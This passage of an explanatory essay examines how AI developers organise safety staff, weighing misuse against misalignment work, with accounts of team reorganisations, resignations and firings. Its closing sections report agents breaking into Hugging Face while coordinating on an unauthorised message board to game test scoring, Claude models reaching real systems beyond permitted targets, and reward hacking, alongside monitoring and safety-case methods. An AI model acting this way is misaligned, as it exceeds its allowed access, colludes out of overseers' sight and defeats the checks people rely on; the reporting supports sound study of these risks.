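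The two accounts describe nearly the same arrangement but differ on whether several specialists under one head of safety still amount to a Preparedness team. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to a narrower subject, the implications of self-improving AI, and nobody seems to have lost a job.

TNW counted this as the third safety group OpenAI had disbanded, after its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. In February the company had also dissolved its seven-person "mission alignment" team, which was meant to keep its work true to its founding aim of benefiting humanity. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment until he resigned in 2024, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". He knew the company from the inside, but has since worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

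### Should safety staff sit inside product teams?

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo quoted by PYMNTS that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. He wanted to bring safety work closer to product development by giving safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. Someone who joins a project in its first month can change its design, but a separate team that sees the finished model a week before launch can do little except approve it or start a dispute.

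A central team's warnings can also go unread. Its members write the assessments, but other people know the models best. TNW noted that many security departments have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason. Facebook's integrity teams used the same design.

One argument against putting safety specialists in product teams is that their pay and promotion may depend on a manager whose success depends on launching the product. They can still object, but they would have to object to their own boss. A separate safety team has its own boss, who can take objections higher.

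Dividing risks by subject can also hide a danger that spans several subjects. Suppose a new model is fairly good at both breaking into computers and biology. The cybersecurity lead and the biology lead might each judge it just below the level that calls for stricter safeguards, and neither would be responsible for asking whether it could steal a laboratory's data and then explain how to use it. If something goes wrong later, regulators and reporters can also question one named team about what it knew more easily than a dozen people in different departments who share the responsibility.

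OpenAI's new structure has features of both designs. The specialists share a head, Jain, which partly answers the objection about managers, but Jain reports to Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety. A dispute between people who want to train or release a model and people who want to wait may therefore reach a single executive responsible for both sides. How well this works depends on whether Jain can appeal to the leaders or the board when Glaese decides against her. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether she can.

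### Releases that OpenAI held back

The new arrangement was tested in September, when OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating for cyber capability, the first time any of its models had received it. According to Infobae, the company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and launch while it strengthened protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. TNW, which was otherwise critical, conceded that something inside OpenAI had slowed the model down.

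Later that month OpenAI went further and decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the decision on 28 September. The model had been due in October, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Unlike adult mode, this was a flagship product, and OpenAI gave safety as the reason for stopping it.

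These decisions are good evidence that safety findings can stop a release, but weaker evidence of safeguards staff's authority, because OpenAI hasn't said who made them. Jain's teams may have insisted, or Altman may have decided for himself after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over the summer. OpenAI's restraint in September fits uncomfortably well with Jeff Allen's account of Facebook, where staff were listened to only after bad press.

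Content moderation and adversarial machine learning staff probably use whatever authority they have more often to change products than to stop them. When Anthropic's tests suggested that its computer-operating tool might increase spam, the product team could still launch with extra protections, so the Safeguards team didn't need to block the launch. Outsiders know of such changes mainly because developers choose to describe them.

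David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, oversaw those for 12 launches, and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, so his job was to analyse and explain decisions that other people made. He resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He also criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear.

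OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It did so with GPT-6.1 Astra, but Robinson's main point was about the usual pace of work, not exceptional cases. According to Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds*, he wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and he compared the safeguards they need with those in aviation and nuclear power. In aviation, a government regulator must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, so the regulator can still block it if a safety engineer loses an argument inside the company. Safeguards staff at AI developers have mostly lacked such outside support.

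### Why departures are a poor sample

Resignations reach the news when somebody writes an essay or a letter, and angry or alarmed people are more likely to write one. Suppose a developer employs 300 safeguards staff and 15% leave in a year for ordinary reasons, such as pay, children or boredom. If two of those 45 people publish a protest, the public hears from them and not from the other 43 or the 255 who stayed.

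Turnover at these companies is also high outside safety teams. TNW cites a Business Insider count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI by August 2026, including people in finance and sales. To show that safety staff leave because they lose conflicts with product goals, a researcher would need to compare their departure rate with that of other departments, and no developer publishes either rate.

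The sample is also uneven across companies. Most of the cases here come from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, one from Meta, and none from Google DeepMind. DeepMind may have had fewer conflicts, but its restrictions on publishing, which Nicholas Carlini has complained about, may also have kept some from becoming public. OpenAI attracts more reporters, and its employees seem unusually willing to talk to them.

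Staff who stay may have won their arguments, or they may have lost and kept quiet. Fear of being fired could lead more of them to keep quiet. In early October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) called a "breach of trust". The company said an internal review had found violations of its rules on confidential information.

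The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had attributed his dismissal to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that they had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's short-term interests, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking openly, and gave no further details.

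Without the documents, outsiders can't judge whether the three broke a reasonable rule. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reported their prediction that other safety staff will now be afraid to raise concerns. That could happen whether or not they broke such a rule, because colleagues who are unsure what is allowed may hold back even permissible concerns.

Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI had good reason to confirm that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, since the decision made it look careful, but no company has a similar reason to announce that it went ahead with a launch against its safeguards team's advice.

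## Did their arrival turn the labs' safety work toward misuse?

Moderators and adversarial researchers both study people who abuse a system. Frontier developers hired from both groups, and much of the developers' safety work now concerns customers who abuse models. This alone does not show that the newcomers caused that focus. They may have moved safety work towards misuse and away from misalignment, since people work on the dangers they know and developers gave these people colleagues and money.

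Under the rival explanation, developers changed their priorities first and then hired people who knew how to do the work. Their priorities changed because they had gained millions of customers, faced lawsuits and hearings, and written rules that obliged them to guard dangerous models.

### Is hostile use all they know?

Most, but not all, of the newcomers' expertise concerns hostile users. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025), Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on digital safety at TikTok, lists lessons AI developers could take from platforms. Most of them would apply even if every user meant well. She wants developers to consider safety from the first design, consult the people a product might hurt, and prepare for harm that nobody intended. On the research side, OpenAI's Preparedness team under Aleksander Mądry included model autonomy among its first subjects.

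Vykhrest also doubts that the two communities have influenced each other much. She wrote in November 2025 that people in trust and safety and in AI safety often held separate conversations and didn't share what they had learned. If so, former platform staff had little opportunity to redirect research on misalignment. She was describing the whole field, though, and thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had done better by bringing subject experts into their safety teams.

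### More staff, but what share?

Anthropic has put more people and money into preventing misuse. Besides the 32 openings Axios counted in July 2026, it was advertising by June 2025 for someone to build tests of what its models could do in cyberattacks and weapons development, and to help run automated analysis of cyber harm across all its products. By April 2026 it had a new team, Safeguards Labs. According to Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, the team tries out new protections on stored data and small portions of live traffic, then hands the successful ones to the teams that run the product.

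Growth in misuse work doesn't establish a shift towards it, because other safety work may have grown faster. Suppose a developer has 50 people working on misuse and 50 on misalignment, and two years later it has 200 and 250. The misuse staff has quadrupled, but its share of the total has fallen from 50% to 44%. No developer seems to publish figures that divide its safety staff this way, so the evidence has to come from team charters, publications and departures, which suggest different answers for different companies.

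### OpenAI's losses in 2024

The best evidence of a move away from misalignment comes from OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, told Goldman (2024) that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that only about 16 remained in August. Goldman's article, *Exodus at OpenAI*, names ten who left that year, including the co-founder John Schulman and the two heads of the Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The totals are one former employee's estimate, but OpenAI didn't dispute them when it replied that it was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach.

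Kokotajlo blamed OpenAI's growing focus on products. He described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and said communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. He thought people had given up one by one, without planning to leave together. He couldn't speak for all of them, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it.

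He didn't blame moderators or robustness researchers, and few of them at OpenAI could have pushed anyone aside in 2024. By August, Dave Willner and Mądry no longer ran their teams, and Ben Nimmo worked with only a handful of other investigators. Zico Kolter joined the board after most of the departures. The recent hires that Goldman cited as signs of a commercial shift were a chief financial officer, a chief product officer and a former Meta executive in charge of strategic initiatives.

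OpenAI's public account of its safety work did give misuse a prominent place that year. In May, the month it dissolved the Superalignment team, OpenAI published a list of ten safety practices for a summit of governments in Seoul. Monitoring for abuse, protecting children and election integrity each had their own entry. Alignment research shared an entry with other safety research, and the benefits OpenAI mentioned there were fewer factual errors and fewer harmful answers, even under jailbreaks. The list is a poor guide to OpenAI's budgets, because child safety and elections are easier to explain to ministers than the control of future systems. Still, it fits Kokotajlo's picture of a company mainly concerned with its present products.

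Some of the work on misalignment continued. Kokotajlo said some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. Outsiders also disputed the group's importance. The prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the fear of AGI was overblown, and would presumably have seen a move towards present-day harms as an improvement.

### No such decline at Anthropic or Google DeepMind

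Anthropic hired heavily for misuse work and kept publishing on misalignment. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, has sections on security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The safeguards goal covers dangerous use of Anthropic's models by customers and inside the company, and the alignment goal is to keep the models from causing harm on their own.

The company has also begun to assess misalignment the way it assesses weapons risks. It published a pilot report on the risk that its own model might sabotage the company's work. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the speaker said the report was the first document from a frontier developer that could reasonably be called a safety case on the danger of losing control of a model. A safety case is a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough. Anthropic promised similar reports for every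 later model that advances the frontier. In its report of 14 August 2026, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The report also disclosed a failure in misuse prevention. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but it ran contractors' chats without those classifiers until April 2026. A company that had put misuse ahead of everything else would probably have noticed the gap sooner.

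Publications are weaker evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published work on finding questions that make a model act out of character, on making simulated audits harder for a model to tell from real use, and on an automated agent that repairs unsafe behaviour through further training. All of these concern the model's own conduct, as expected on the alignment researchers' blog. The posts show that this work continued, but not what share of the company's research it was.

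Google DeepMind's plan for AGI safety also covers both misuse and misalignment, with separate measures for each. Filan (2025) interviewed Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote the plan, about these measures in episode 45 of his podcast on AI safety research. So among these companies, only OpenAI clearly lost staff working on misalignment, and the people best placed to know attributed that loss to products.

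### Which came first?

If the newcomers changed the developers' priorities, the change should follow their arrival. The dates mostly run the other way.

| Date | Developer | Event | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2022 | OpenAI | Willner becomes head of trust and safety | Hiring |
| August 2022 | OpenAI | Researchers publish their work on moderation classifiers | Research |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT launches | Product |
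| September 2023 | Anthropic | First version of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Company rule |
| January 2024 | Anthropic | Advertisement for a trust and safety enforcement lead | Hiring |
| January 2025 | Anthropic | Constitutional Classifiers | Research |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Nicholas Carlini announces his move | Hiring |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 | Company rule applied |
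| After May 2025 | Anthropic | Dave Orr's hiring notice for the Safeguards team | Hiring |

At Anthropic, the commitment to guard against dangerous models fairly clearly came before the effort to expand the enforcement group. Anthropic dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires better safeguards for models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, to September 2023. Four months later it was looking for someone to build up the enforcement group. It built classifiers partly to practice for releasing such a model, applied stricter protections to Opus 4, and then recruited more people to maintain them. Orr, the new head of Safeguards, wrote in his notice that the company was recruiting because it had activated the protections and now had to do a great job of stopping Claude from helping people with dangerous capabilities.

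Carlini's move and the founding of the Safeguards Research Team came slightly before the activation, so they weren't a response to it. But both came well after Anthropic adopted the policy.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long warned about people using AI to do harm, according to Axios. In a January 2026 essay, he said biological attacks worried him most. He saw a serious risk that, over several years and among millions of potential attackers, someone would carry out a major attack that might kill millions, though he didn't expect one as soon as it became possible. Given those views, he would not have needed former moderators to persuade him to hire biologists.

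OpenAI's dates are harder to fit to either explanation. Its moderation research and Willner's appointment both preceded ChatGPT, so a mass audience can't have prompted them. Willner, who was then new to the company, probably didn't start the research either. OpenAI was already selling GPT-3 to other firms under a usage policy and needed some way to enforce it. The mass audience explains the later growth much better. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, as Vykhrest notes, so OpenAI had a large platform's problems before it had the staff to handle them.

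Courts and legislators pushed developers to address a harm that neither "misuse" nor "misalignment" describes well. Vykhrest's examples of this pressure are congressional hearings on a Meta policy that had let chatbots engage children in romantic conversations, and lawsuits by parents whose teenagers killed themselves after using AI companions. The teenagers weren't misusing the chatbots, and the chatbots weren't pursuing aims of their own in the sense that alignment researchers usually worry about. Developers responded by hiring child safety specialists and consulting clinicians, and the argument about hostile users would leave out most of these people.

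One weakness in the rival explanation is that it doesn't explain where the company rules came from. When Anthropic wrote its rules, it already employed people who had studied adversarial examples, such as Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson. There is no public record of what either contributed to the policy. Their field's ideas may have influenced Anthropic's priorities from the start, but that would be different from a wave of recruits changing those priorities after 2022.

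Better evidence for the newcomers' influence would be a case where executives ignored a danger until a former platform employee or robustness researcher raised it, and the company then spent heavily on addressing it. Such cases may exist inside the companies, but none is well documented in public.

### The argument under Orr's notice

Whether a move towards misuse would be a mistake is a separate question, which people argued about in the replies to Orr's recruitment notice, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. Orr wanted strong machine learning experts and said they needed no particular safety experience.

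One commenter thought most people who could do the job should do something else, because work on misalignment reduces the probability of an AI catastrophe much more. The commenter argued that misuse poses less risk than misalignment, and that misuse through a company's own service is closer to being solved, or at least to having a cheap solution. In the commenter's view, safeguards on these services also cover only a small part of misuse, because people can use open models or stolen ones. The commenter expected thieves to steal powerful models unless companies did much more to prevent it, and added that most misuse through companies' services involves companies other than Anthropic.

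This argument is essentially a multiplication. Suppose misuse makes up 30% of the total risk, a fifth of that passes through developers' own services, and Anthropic handles a quarter of that fifth. Perfect safeguards at Anthropic would then remove 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1.5%, of the total risk. If every other developer copied them with equal success, the figure would rise to 6%. If the same methods also reduced the other 70% of the risk, misalignment, by a tenth, they would remove another 7 percentage points. The numbers are invented, but the disagreement is over whether the work spreads beyond one company and one kind of harm, since it looks minor if it doesn't.

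Orr entirely agreed that alignment was very important, but replied that influence also spreads between companies, and that he had felt Anthropic's himself at Google DeepMind. Someone else asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing its safeguards research, since other companies could then use it. The person answering for Anthropic said it certainly planned to.

A third participant thought the main case for the job was that safeguards work might also help with misalignment, by supplying technical methods and by helping with the politics of getting companies to adopt protections. The participant found it reasonable to think that this benefit was substantial, perhaps comparable to that of fairly thoughtful work on Anthropic's alignment science team, especially for someone who aimed for it. Their default advice to people worried about misalignment was still to join the alignment team.

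The critic's claim that the problem is nearly solved is strongest for narrow subjects. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers for weapons questions take little compute and seem hard to defeat. The claim is weaker for cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders often make requests that look the same.

The point about open models is harder to answer. In another discussion, Orr said he thought makers of open models keep up with the leaders largely through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. If he is right, enforcement staff who ban customers for distilling Claude also delay open models that would escape Anthropic's safeguards. But they would only delay them, and the delay might be short.

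Anthropic's own plans give some support to the transfer argument. Anthropic expected its Safeguards Research Team to look for early warning signs of misalignment as well as for jailbreaks. An essay from Anthropic's alignment researchers proposes an approach it calls "putting up bumpers", after the barriers on a bowling lane. Developers would assume that they may accidentally build a misaligned model, and set up several largely independent ways of catching it early, including red-teaming and monitoring after release. Methods have also transferred in the other direction. According to Goldman, some of the most effective ways of stopping current models from writing malware or explaining bioweapons came from researchers who were working on AGI.

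### Summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, several models did harm that no hostile customer had asked for, which gave the transfer argument a practical test. OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures during limited internal use that its tests before deployment had not covered. It described the episode on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), explaining that a model that keeps trying for hours has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

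Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

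On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, which it summarised a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from a test environment that an outside company had mistakenly left connected to the internet. On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online, in a case where testers had deliberately given it internet access.

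The testers had asked these models to attack something, so they expected hacking, but the models went beyond the targets the testers had in mind. Anthropic's misconfigured environment was partly an ordinary human error. But according to a letter from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, which quotes Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

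#### What the companies reused

Monitoring carried over best. OpenAI added checks on the whole course of a task, for much the same reason that Anthropic had begun to judge customers by their accounts instead of single messages. Anthropic added real-time monitoring, more secure test environments and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026).

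The investigations also resembled threat intelligence. Staff read through records to find out who had done what, how and why, but they were investigating models, and the records included the models' reasoning. Both companies turned to METR for an outside view. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that OpenAI had already published METR's review while Anthropic was still planning one.

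OpenAI's public disclosure of its failure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own test transcripts two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic found that its earliest incident dated from April. Social media companies were much slower to learn from each other. Vykhrest recalls that they had no formal way to share intelligence about terrorist content until they set up a joint forum, after years of Islamic State propaganda.

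Monitoring, investigation and disclosure are also common in computer security, so the labs' use of them doesn't prove that former platform staff or robustness researchers introduced them.

#### What did not fit

There was no customer to warn, ban or refer to the police, and usage policies do not bind models. The nearest equivalent to enforcement was to stop the work. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, and Anthropic halted its outside cybersecurity tests for a time.

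The classifiers didn't help because the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's models to see what the models could do. That makes sense if the concern is misuse by customers, since nobody outside can use the model during a test, but it leaves a gap if the model itself is the danger.

The transcripts had existed since April, but nobody had examined them for this kind of behaviour. Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a critic's interpretation, but the delay of about three months gives it some support. A test environment also has no users to report abuse.

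Testing before release also failed, and Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Carlini and his colleagues argue that attacks can be used to rule out accidental misbehaviour, but this works only if the attacker has looked in the right places. In these cases, a wrongly connected network and a task worth completing were enough to cause the misbehaviour.

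Anthropic has since adapted the method to the new problem. One added test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic deliberately sets it up wrongly, so that the model can't succeed without leaving the permitted targets, and then sees what the model does. An expert in jailbreaks would have to learn to design such situations instead of prompts.

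The remedy also lies partly in training, where neither profession had much experience. Anthropic has been fixing or removing training exercises that reward bad behaviour. It expects this to get harder as models improve, because they become better at reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In August it reported some success in having Claude develop ways to correct alignment failures, but cautioned that the failures it studied were narrower than those in real products, and that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure.

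The incidents changed staffing as well as methods. Anthropic temporarily assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, ITPro reported. For comparison, OpenAI's entire AGI safety group had about 30 people before the departures of 2024. Because the engineers came from product work, Anthropic did not have to take them from work on misuse or misalignment. It moved them within weeks of discovering that its models had broken into real systems, much as Facebook had set up integrity teams after the Russian campaign of 2016.
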